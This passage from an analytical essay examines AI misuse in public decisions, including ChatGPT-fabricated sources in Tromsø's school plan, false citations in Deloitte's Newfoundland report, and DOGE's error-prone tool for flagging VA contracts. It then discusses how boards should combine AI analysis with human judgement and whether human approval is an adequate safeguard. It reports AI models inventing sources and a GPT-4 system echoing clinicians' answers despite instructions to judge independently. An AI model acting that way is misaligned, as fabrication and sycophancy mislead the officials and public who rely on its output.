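It is less clear that the fabricated sources led to the departure of the chief executive, Stig Tore Johnsen. Giske and colleagues list his departure among the consequences of their reporting on the school plan. Rypeng and colleagues say that the direct cause was a contract to renovate a school building, which he had signed without authority. The second explanation is more convincing, since iTromsø itself reported in a headline on 30 September 2025 that he had withdrawn after new whistleblower reports. There was still an indirect link, because the municipality had broken procurement rules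 when it hired a consultant for the school project, and this led both newspapers to ask about its other contracts. Both accounts are entries for a journalism prize, so each team has reason to emphasise its own newspaper's part.

The newspapers also wanted the ChatGPT logs, which would show what the staff had asked for and what they had copied. The municipality refused, and iTromsø, Nordlys and the public broadcaster NRK appealed. *The Tromsø AI Scandal*, a blog post by the software vendor Velatir, says that the municipality first called the logs internal documents and later argued that they were only "electronic traces". iTromsø then found that the municipality had sent the logs to PwC, which made it hard to argue that there were no documents to release.

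The appeal went to the county governor (Statsforvalteren), the state's representative in the region, who ruled after several months that Norway's freedom-of-information law covers chat logs. The municipality then handed over several hundred pages. The ruling mattered because without the logs, outsiders would have had to rely on what staff remembered. But the law has exemptions, and a public body can't release logs it hasn't kept. Staff can also delete conversations from a private account. In the United States, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Cascade PBS, 2025) drew on thousands of pages of similar logs, which a reporter obtained through public records requests in Washington State.

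### Did the AI output affect the proposal?

PwC concluded that the proposal would have been the same without the fabricated sources. Those sources were in a chapter about school size and quality, but the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools, and the proposal was for the same thing.

This is plausible for the fabricated sources themselves, because ChatGPT added them to an existing text, so they can't have led its author to the claims. The municipality also had a strong financial motive that did not depend on any research. In August 2026 the county governor reported Tromsø to the register of municipalities under state financial control, according to Statsforvalteren's *Innmelding i ROBEK* (2026).

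But PwC goes further and says the use of AI had no effect on the content of the proposal, which its own findings don't support. The 2021 decision explains why the plan closed schools, but not why it closed Lunheim rather than another school. The group had spent a lot of time on a matrix for scoring each school, then dropped it because the criteria were hard to quantify. The evidence document still described the matrix. The final plan listed ten criteria, including capacity, the condition of the buildings, traffic and the best interests of the child, but didn't explain how the group had weighed them against the council's principles. PwC wrote that it was unclear what had decided the proposed structure, so it could not rule out that AI had played a part.

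PwC also seems to have overlooked the order of the council's principles. The preference for fewer and larger schools ranked below three others: the quality of education and children's contact with others their age, financial sustainability, and a systematic analysis before any change. Where principles conflicted, the higher ones took precedence. If real research had shown that larger schools would make education worse in Tromsø, the council would have had a reason under its own rules to keep the small ones, so an honest research chapter could have changed the plan.

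PwC's evaluation is also a weak basis for ruling out an effect. PwC worked for the municipality and consulted it when choosing documents. It had about three months, looked at the case only in general terms and did not independently verify what people told it. These limits are normal for such a review, and PwC states them openly.

On 24 September 2025, almost three months after PwC's report, iTromsø reported that ChatGPT had been asked which schools could close. The municipality had sent PwC the chat logs, but PwC's description of how the project used AI mentions the summary and the sources, not this question.

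The question alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT influenced the list. Tromsø had 36 school buildings and proposed to close eight schools. If ChatGPT had picked eight at random, about 1.8 of them would have been on the municipality's list (8 × 8 ÷ 36). Even a larger overlap wouldn't prove influence, because a model with information about which schools were half empty and run down would tend to pick the same ones as a human planner. The dates would be more informative. If the group asked before it had a list, and the answer contained a school that no earlier draft had mentioned, ChatGPT probably had some influence. If the list was already complete, the group was more likely checking or justifying it.

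iTromsø's journalists make the opposite claim to PwC's, that AI text took the place of local analysis. Their first evidence was an AI detector. They gave a language model 800 words of instructions, with examples of AI-generated text and of municipal documents from before 2020, and then fed it the report paragraph by paragraph. It found that many paragraphs on research and on the best interests of the child resembled AI text. Two experts approved the method, but Giske and colleagues give no error rate and accept that the detector can show only a resemblance. Officials could write smooth, vague prose long before ChatGPT.

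The logs are much better evidence. According to Giske and colleagues, they confirmed that ChatGPT had produced a large part of the text the detector had flagged. If that part includes the roughly eight-page assessment of children's best interests in the evidence document, then AI text was part of the material for one of the ten criteria. PwC's argument about the research chapter doesn't cover this possibility.

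Still, it is doubtful that the group would have done the analysis without ChatGPT, because it was short of time, staff and expertise. iTromsø also reported that the documents contained 100 arithmetic errors and several pages copied from older research, so the group could have filled a chapter without ChatGPT. *KI-skandalene avslører et større problem i offentlig sektor* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026), a comment piece on Tromsø and a second municipality, Asker, argues that people cause most errors in public administration. The Tromsø case partly supports this, though ChatGPT made the gaps in the group's work easier to hide.

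The municipality had reports on the condition of all 36 buildings, traffic assessments and forecasts of pupil numbers, but there was no clear link between this local data and the choice of schools. iTromsø obtained the documents and searched them with its own AI system, which gave references that the journalists could check.

The newspaper's own analysis needs checking as well. The municipality said journeys to school would stay within acceptable limits. iTromsø's map suggested some would exceed the county's limits of 45 minutes each way for primary pupils and 60 for older ones. But a journalist made the map with code written by an AI assistant. Giske and colleagues also name the service they say they used to calculate the journeys, but that service finds the coordinates of addresses, not routes or travel times.

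PwC is probably right that the fabricated sources did not determine the plan, but it has not shown that AI played no part in it. The newspaper is right that much of the report was thin and that ChatGPT wrote a good deal of it. It has not shown that the analysis would have been better without ChatGPT.

### Evidence for a choice already made

If PwC is right, the research chapter had no effect on the plan, and its purpose was to justify a choice that the municipality had already made. On the first day, Barbara Vögele, a Green Party politician in Tromsø, said that the chapter seemed to start from a conclusion its writers had been asked to support.

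Planners looked for convenient evidence long before AI, and some hire consultants to find it. A planner who searches a library may find no support, or a study that contradicts the plan, but a language model can produce apparent support in seconds even if no real evidence exists. This may not change the planner's mind, but it can persuade the proposal's readers. If the university staff had not looked up the references, the council might have voted on the plan believing that research supported it. PwC didn't examine that effect, because the proposal never reached a vote.

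Deloitte made a similar defence in Canada. Newfoundland and Labrador paid the firm almost 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a plan to address the province's shortage of health workers. The plan was released in May 2025. That November The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan cited at least four papers that did not appear to exist. One citation listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, as an author. She said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

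Deloitte told Fortune that it stood by its recommendations. It said that AI had helped with a small number of research citations but had not written the report, and that correcting the citations would not affect the findings.

That may be true, since a plan of more than 500 pages doesn't depend on four citations, but Deloitte's assurance is not enough to establish it. The Independent found that some of the false citations supported statements about cost-effectiveness, and a province deciding whether to pay nurses extra to stay needs to know whether such payments work. To show that its findings were unaffected, Deloitte could find the statement each false citation supported and either cite a real study for it or remove it. It could then check whether any recommendation depended on a removed statement. If none did, Deloitte would be right about the findings, but the government could still question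 paying for citations that made no difference to them.

The two cases differ in who had the duty to check. In Tromsø, the municipality's own staff wrote the report. Newfoundland bought its plan from a large firm, and the health department could reasonably have expected the firm to check the references. The department still published the plan, and a librarian could have tested a sample of the references before the department paid the last invoice.

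### Sorting veterans' contracts

AI helped to support a proposal in these two cases, but at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) it helped to choose what to cut. VA's plan to close and replace hospitals and clinics had collapsed in 2022. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and VA had about 90,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that gave contracts to a language model, asked which ones VA could do without, and labelled those "munchable".

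ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025 in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each one, a few pages, and the model often got the value wrong. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Someone with no understanding of language models could have noticed this mistake by sorting the list by value and seeing the same figure a thousand times.

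The larger problem was the question itself. Whether a hospital can do without a contract depends on what its staff can do themselves and what would stop if the contractor left, and this information is rarely in a contract's opening pages. The engineer who runs a laboratory would know from working there that a sequencing machine is useless without maintenance, but the model was given only the text.

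It is unclear how many cuts resulted from the program. VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen cancellations to the program's list. One contract was for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research, and another for analysing blood samples for a VA research project. VA might have cancelled some of the matched contracts anyway. Lavingia accepted that the program had made mistakes and said nobody should simply follow its output. VA said its own staff had taken part in the contract reviews.

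If staff reviewed every flagged contract carefully, the program was a crude filter whose wrong flags cost them time. But a filter can also go wrong in the other direction, by passing over wasteful contracts that nobody then examines. A flag may also reverse the burden of proof, so that the people who rely on a contract have to defend it while the program doesn't have to give a good reason for cutting it. (A later section considers whether human approval protects against this.)

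In all three cases, people inside the organisation could have found the errors with ordinary checks, but outsiders made them public.

| Case | What the AI did | Who could have caught the error | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø school closures, 2025 | Produced at least seven fabricated sources and much of the text of the evidence document | The writers, the colleagues who saw the comment in the draft, and the managers who received the text on a Friday | University staff who checked the references for a consultation response |
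| Newfoundland and Labrador health workforce plan, 2025 | Helped with citations, at least four of which appear to be false | Deloitte's reviewers and the health department that published the plan | Journalists at The Independent |
| US Veterans Affairs contracts, 2025 | Flagged more than 2,000 contracts as dispensable and misstated the value of many | The DOGE team, and VA staff who managed or relied on the contracts | ProPublica's reporters, after VA had cancelled some of the contracts |

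## How should a group combine an AI analysis with what its members know?

In Tromsø, somebody doubted the sources before publication, but nobody was assigned to check them. A hospital can assign that job by following a fixed five-step procedure for each closure decision. The planning team first separates factual questions from value questions, then asks people to estimate the facts before they see the AI analysis. Next, it collects local knowledge in a form that someone can check. It then compares the answers and reruns the analysis with corrected inputs. The board discusses whether to close the service only after these four steps. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on a closure, so the evidence comes from studies of single steps, mostly in medicine, conservation and hiring.

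### Separating facts from values

The planning team has to break "Should we close the maternity unit?" into smaller questions, because nobody can estimate the answer to the whole question. Some are factual, such as how many births the district will have in 2035, how long the journey to the other hospital takes on a January night, and whether that hospital can staff the extra beds. These have right answers, even if nobody will learn them for years. Others are about values, such as how much extra travel a better-staffed unit is worth.

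Some questions combine facts and value judgements. "Is the unit safe?" depends partly on how often complications occur and partly on how much risk the board will accept. A planner who asks a language model this question may get an answer based on an unstated threshold for acceptable risk. It is better to ask the model for the complication rate and let the board choose the threshold.

Structured expert elicitation, a family of methods for getting numerical estimates from experts, makes the same separation. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues explain in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) that decision-makers often treat such estimates like data, so the methods restrict the questions to facts, expressed as numbers and probabilities. The wording also has to be precise. "Journey time" could start at the emergency call or when the ambulance leaves the patient's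 house. If an ambulance lead and a model use different definitions, they will seem to disagree when they don't.

The board can settle one value question at this stage by setting the weights for quality, cost and access before anyone scores the options.

### Judging before seeing the AI analysis

Next, people who know something about a question write down an estimate and their reasons. The ambulance lead should estimate the journey time on the hill road, and managers at the receiving hospital should estimate how many midwives they can recruit. A lay board member who has never driven the road would add little by guessing how long it takes. Hemming and colleagues asked each person for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they were that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. Earlier research had found that this format reduces overconfidence.

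The AI system also has to work without seeing the members' estimates. The GPT-4 system that Everett and colleagues tested echoed clinicians' answers even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. A planner should therefore keep everyone's estimates out of the prompt and withhold the AI analysis until every member has submitted an estimate.

Much of the case for members making their own judgement before seeing the AI's rests on what happens when the AI is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, participants without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion and explanation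 immediately.

The researchers also tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts or delays that make people think before they accept an answer. Participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or click a button to request it. With these designs, they picked the right ingredient 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, a clear improvement but still well below the 49% for people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a pause.

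Forcing did not improve overall accuracy (57%, against 56% without it). This implies that, with forcing, participants used the AI slightly less when it was right, and answered roughly 67% of those questions correctly instead of 72%. If so, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A good diagnostic system may be wrong less often than that, but forecasts of births at one small unit in 2035 could easily be wrong that often. Participants also viewed the forcing designs less favourably and found them more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

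Other experiments have had mixed results on whether judging before seeing the AI's advice improves accuracy overall. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found that physicians diagnosed most accurately when they received the AI's advice after making their own initial diagnosis. But *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites one experiment in which the order made no significant difference, and others in which experts who judged first underused an AI that was more accurate than they were.

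Fogliato, Chappidi and Lungren (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a similar problem among 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment, which suggests why the results are so mixed. Judging first can improve people's overall level of reliance on the AI, but it doesn't necessarily help them tell which cases the AI judges better than they do.

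Making a judgement before seeing the AI's doesn't reliably improve the final estimate. Its main use in a closure decision is to record what people believed before the AI's figure could influence them. If the ambulance lead has written 30 minutes and the AI forecast is 18, someone can look for the reason. If the lead sees 18 first and writes 20, the difference looks too small to investigate, and the winter road closure behind the lead's higher estimate may never come up. The lead's stubbornness also matters less here than a clinician's would in a diagnosis, because the lead doesn't make the final decision.

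### Recording local knowledge

To correct a model, the planning team needs the facts behind an estimate as well as the estimate itself, recorded so that an analyst can check and use them. Each entry should give the claim, its source, and the model input it would change. The entries below are invented examples for a maternity unit.

| Claim | Source to check | Input it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The hill road closes for about three months each winter | Highways authority's closure records | Road map in the travel-time model |
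| The new bypass cuts six minutes from the summer journey | Ambulance journey logs since it opened | Road speeds |
| 400 new homes will be ready by 2028 | Planning permission and the builder's timetable | Number of women of childbearing age |
| Only two of the ten midwives would move to the other site | Anonymous staff survey | Midwives available at the receiving hospital |

An entry with nothing in the last column may still be important. "Residents built this hospital with their own money" would not change a forecast, but the board should hear it when discussing values. In other cases, the column is blank because the model has no input for something that matters, such as flooding, and the analyst has to add one.

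People should fill in this form before they read the AI analysis, because the analysis may make them pay less attention to what they know. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Without the AI, the history helped them most in the cases where it was most valuable, but when they had both, they did worst in those cases. It was reasonable to rely somewhat less on the history, since a more precise reading of the image leaves less for it to add, but its contribution fell by about 2.6 times as much as that would justify. The radiologists worked as hard as before, but they engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

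### Comparing the answers and rerunning the analysis

The team can now put everyone's estimates next to the AI's. The classic way to do this is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. A newer version, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), adds an open discussion. Participants estimate privately, see the group's figures, discuss their reasons with a facilitator and estimate privately again. The organiser then averages the second estimates. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used this protocol, keeping scores anonymous in both rounds and not seeking consensus, so that peer pressure wouldn't distort judgement.

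Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and later checked the estimates against the real figures. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates. Both individual and group estimates improved in the second round, after discussion, partly because the discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording.

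Some of the groups' success is arithmetic, because the average of several estimates can't be further from the truth than those estimates are on average. But a hospital can't simply ask its best expert instead. In the earlier research that Hemming and colleagues review, one person sometimes beat the group, but organisers could rarely tell in advance who it would be, and experience and qualifications were often a poor guide.

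Discussion of a closure should focus on the largest disagreements. Suppose the ambulance lead and two paramedics estimate a journey at 30, 28 and 35 minutes, and the AI analysis gives 18. The facilitator should ask what each figure includes, and the form will show that the model treats the hill road as open all year. The analyst then corrects the road map and reruns the model, and the participants estimate again. If a gap remains that nobody can explain, the team can average the estimates or report the range. It should not count the three staff estimates as independent if they come from people at the same ambulance station.

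Agreement between the group and the AI also needs checking, because both can make the same mistake. Before accepting an AI figure, each participant could write down the input they think is most likely to be wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, combined with AI explanations, reduced overreliance and made predictions of diabetes more accurate. Explanations alone seem to help less. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found that explanations raised medical students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption adds to people's mental load and can worsen their performance, so the group should use such prompts only for the few figures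 that could change the decision.

Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that structured elicitation can be slow and expensive, especially if the experts have to meet in one place. They ran theirs remotely and had to invite 305 people to get 76 participants. A hospital needs far fewer. If 12 people each spent an hour on each of the two rounds and two hours on the discussion, they would use 48 hours of staff time, which would cost little compared with a public consultation.

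The reef questions also had answers that the researchers could soon check. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for trials in rare diseases, warns that nobody can ensure that experts' beliefs are accurate, and recommends comparing them with the trial's data once they are available. A hospital could likewise compare its experts' estimates of births and ambulance journeys with the actual figures for the year after a closure.

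### Leaving the choice until last

Once the board has the best facts it can get, it can use the mediating assessments protocol to run the meeting where it weighs them. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Lovallo, Kahneman and Sibony, describes the protocol. According to NZ Herald, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that one of its essential purposes is "to delay intuition".

The decision-makers agree in advance on the few assessments that matter most. For a maternity unit these might be future births, travel, staffing and cost. Each chapter of the board paper covers one and ends with a rating of how strongly its evidence supports or counts against the proposal. The board goes through the chapters in order, and members hold back general comments until they have seen all the ratings. Assessments that could settle the decision on their own come first. If the receiving hospital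 can't staff the extra beds, for example, there is no point in debating the savings.

The evidence for this protocol comes mainly from hiring. Dozens of studies have found that structured interviews, in which interviewers rate each trait separately before forming an overall view, lead to more accurate choices than unstructured ones. In 1956 Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army score recruits on six traits. The average score predicted performance better than the interviewers' old overall impressions had. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average score gave the best predictions.

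An army can compare thousands of recruits' scores with their later performance, but a board can't do this with closures. For business decisions, Lovallo and his co-authors' evidence is mainly the experience of one venture capital firm, whose members say the protocol saves time and has led to some better investments. They admit measuring its effects will take years. They say it takes very little extra effort, which is believable if the planning team has already written the chapters.

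Members of a hospital board should probably rate each chapter before they see the proposed rating. In the published version, they consider whether to accept or amend the project team's rating, so they see it before forming their own. If a language model drafted the chapter, that rating could be the model's.

The other change is to use explicit weights. Lovallo and his co-authors advise against them because executives dislike them and they leave no room for intuition. That advice may suit a company buying a competitor, but a public board has to explain its decision to people who will lose a service. If the board publishes its weights, residents can see how much access counted, and the board can still depart from the weighted total as long as it gives a reason.

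### A second person to settle disagreements

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for factual questions that have a yes-or-no answer and come up many times. A person and an AI judge separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

This gives the same answer as a majority vote among the AI and two people, except that the second person often has nothing to do. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

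p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases in which both people would be right, so the AI's answer makes no difference. The second covers cases in which only one of them would be right and the AI is right too. With accuracies of 0.7 for people and 0.8 for the AI, the result is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.826, which is better than the AI alone or a majority vote of three people (0.784). The second person has to judge only 38% of cases.

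The gain is small and easily lost. If the AI's accuracy is 0.9, the rule's accuracy is 0.868, and the hospital would do better to follow the AI. Shared errors have a similar effect. Berger and colleagues model them by letting the AI and the second person sometimes copy the first person's answer. They measure dependence with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. The table applies their model to accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, with the same kappa between the two people as between the first person and the AI.

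| Kappa | Accuracy of the rule | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 9.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.7% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 78.9% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 19.1% |

Above a kappa of about 0.14, the rule is less accurate than the AI alone, because when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, they agree and nobody asks the second person (see the last column).

Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than the rule on all six datasets. The reason to use the rule is therefore that a person approves every answer, which matters where people would not accept an AI acting alone.

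In a closure, the rule would suit sorting several thousand consultation responses. A person and a language model could each mark whether a response mentions a particular road or bus route, and a second person could settle any disagreements. The hospital can measure the accuracy of all three on a sample and also check some of the answers on which the first person and the model agreed.

The rule doesn't suit the decision on whether to close a service, because there is no right answer against which to measure anyone's accuracy. Two board members who disagree about the value of a shorter journey aren't making errors that cancel out. If the chair and the AI agreed, the rule would also settle the decision with only one human vote.

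### The AI recommendation as an anchor

The law firm Blake Morgan, which wants AI to apply weighted criteria, would use the AI's recommendation as the starting point, or anchor, for the board's debate, provided members first found it valid. The firm recognises the risk of automation bias and wants people to make the final decision.

Some experiments support giving the AI's recommendation early. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched contestants on a television game show and predicted whether they would cooperate or betray their partner. An algorithm predicted this significantly better than people did, and participants relied on its warnings more when they saw them before the video rather than after it. Late advice can also cause resentment. *The Devil's Advocate*, which draws on an experiment with 30 rehabilitation doctors, argues that contradictions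 are more obvious when an AI recommendation arrives after a doctor has made a judgement, and that senior experts in particular may feel threatened.

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice* reports the most relevant test, two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with an algorithm's help. Early advice led to better decisions because teams adopted it more readily, but it also made them put less effort into working out together how the parts of the problem were related. In the second experiment, when the algorithm was poor, teams relied too much on early advice and had reasoned too little to notice, so their performance fell.

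An AI recommendation is therefore a useful anchor if it is sound, but a board can't tell whether it is at the start of a meeting. Blake Morgan rightly makes it a condition that members first find the recommendation valid, but the example of the radiologists who neglected the clinical history suggests that judging validity is hard once people have seen the AI's answer.

A recommendation is also a worse anchor than a forecast, because it contains value judgements. In the invented options appraisal, whether centralising births came out ahead depended on the weight given to access. A board that starts from the recommendation to centralise also starts with someone else's weighting of access, and correcting the journey times won't change that weighting.

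The argument for seeing the AI's answer first is stronger when nobody in the group has anything to add. A team that wants to know how many hospitals nationally have lost maternity units may as well start with the AI's figure and check its source. For a particular closure, the board could see the AI analysis after the rerun, as separate findings on births, travel, staffing and cost. Or a planner could ask a language model for the evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* explores this approach under the name "evaluative AI". It leaves the choice open, though the model still selects the evidence.

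### Bias in local testimony

A serious objection to this procedure is that local people usually want to keep their services. The consultant wants to keep a unit, the midwives want to keep their jobs, and residents want a short journey. If the planning team uses these people's reports to correct the AI analysis, it may replace an accidental error with a systematic bias towards keeping services open.

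Local testimony can be biased by self-interest, but the people who propose a closure have interests too. A manager with a deficit to remove has reason to accept a low birth forecast, so leaving out local testimony would remove only one side's bias. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* advises making each person's role clear when people have more than one role in an expert elicitation, and minimising the effect of their motives. For example, a consultant from the threatened unit can reasonably estimate its births but shouldn't also write the questions.

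The form helps because many claims can be checked without trusting the person who made them. If the highways authority's records show that the road closes every winter, it doesn't matter that the lead who reported it wants to save the unit. Staff at the receiving hospital and the managers who support the closure should get the same form, so that corrections come from both sides.

Testing people on questions with known answers is a weaker safeguard. An ambulance lead who wants to save the unit can give honest estimates for 30 past journeys, because those don't affect the decision, and then exaggerate the estimate that does.

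Bias does the most harm when nobody can check a claim. Suppose a manager says that eight of the ten midwives will move to the new site, and the midwives say only two will. The analyst can test both figures. If centralising is the better option with either figure, the board doesn't have to decide whom to believe. If the result depends on which figure is used, the hospital could offer the midwives posts at the new site before the vote and count how many accept.

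Wanting to keep the unit is a bias only when it distorts someone's answer to a factual question. If the board asks residents how much they value a short journey, "a great deal" is a legitimate answer, even from someone who wants to keep the unit.

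## Does requiring human approval protect against bad decisions?

A board would vote on a closure even if it skipped the whole five-step procedure, because nobody seriously proposes closing a maternity unit automatically on the basis of a forecast. Governments and software vendors often cite this kind of human approval as the main safeguard against bad AI output, so it matters how much protection the vote gives.

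### What approval is supposed to add

One argument for requiring human approval is that it makes somebody accountable for the decision. Residents can question a board's chair at a public meeting and demand her resignation. People can also weigh values, such as longer journeys against better staffing, and they may notice something the data missed, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did when they didn't follow many of the wrong risk scores.

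These benefits require different things of the approver. Residents can question anyone who signed. But to weigh values, a board member has to see the realistic options and the downsides of each. To catch a missing fact, she has to know both the fact and the model's assumptions. Requiring approval guarantees a signature but doesn't ensure that the approver has this information.

### Green's objection

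The best-known critic of such rules is Ben Green (2021), who in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments let agencies use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
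2. This protects the public only if people can reliably catch the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that they can't.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe.
5. When one does harm, the blame falls on the person overseeing it and not on the leaders and vendors who chose it.

Most of Green's evidence is about whether people catch mistakes. A ban on solely automated decisions does little, because an agency can comply by having an official approve everything. Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

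"Meaningful" involvement usually means that the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Most judges can already disagree with the algorithm. Explanations, which are meant to help people understand an algorithm, often increase their trust in wrong advice. In experiments, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A birth forecast could similarly make board members think more about the number of births than about journeys.

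Green's example of false reassurance is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to use the tool in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green argues that this is contradictory, because the tool is useful only if it can change sentences, and in that case a judge's discretion isn't enough protection.

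Green's argument is a strong reason not to treat approval as proof of safety, but it applies less directly to closures. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, and most of his cases concern officials deciding about individuals, often many times a week. A board has longer to think and decides as a group. Its overrides are also harder to classify as mistakes. If members accept a forecast of falling births but keep a maternity unit open because they care more about travel, they haven't got a prediction wrong.

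### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the problem in Green's last step. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level and managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

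Operators don't always take the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the public heard about the overdoses. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the causes. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are.

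In a closure, the person most at risk of unfair blame is probably a junior planner whose manager asks her to "check" an AI summary of 4,000 consultation responses by Friday. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against making scapegoats of people for failures outside their control. A board, however, can refuse to vote or pay for a second analysis, and residents can fairly blame it if it does neither. Tromsø's education director, who stepped down over the fabricated sources, is a mixed case because she had little time to review the text but was responsible for how her department checked its work.

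### A 120-page report and three days to read it

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A board member who receives a 120-page AI-assisted report on Friday and has to vote on a maternity unit on Monday may lack epistemic access, because there is little time to check the report.

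Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. The member has one vote, and more influence if she can get the decision postponed. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Voting to keep a badly staffed unit open is unattractive, but it is a real option. But if most of the midwives have already left because they expected the unit to close, it may close whichever way she votes.

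She also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She could read the whole report in six hours, at three minutes a page, and still not learn that the model treats the hill road as open or that a planner dropped an option in March. A two-page list of the assumptions that could reverse the recommendation if wrong would probably help her more than another week with the same 120 pages.

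Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes paying attention. Someone who starts the report at eleven at night after a day's work may have little of it. Past success can also reduce it. If the last ten reports were sound, she may have stopped checking, a habit psychologists call learned carelessness.

Finally, the approver must want to reduce the risks while giving fair weight to other interests. This is harder if she has promised to remove the hospital's deficit, or if her daughter is pregnant and lives near the unit. Making her accountable may help, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can backfire. If she has to write a report whenever she rejects an AI output, she may approve a doubtful one to avoid the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the role more satisfying could encourage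 better intentions, though designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. This complicates the argument that approval gives residents someone to hold to account. If the member couldn't have discovered the error about the road, she isn't responsible for missing it, although she may be responsible for voting without asking what the model assumed. She may not feel responsible either. In a drone-crash experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one.

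The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, not a test of what works. They also don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because this varies with the decision. A hospital can use them to find out what its board members lack, but not to certify that the board is effective.

### Judgement lost before the vote

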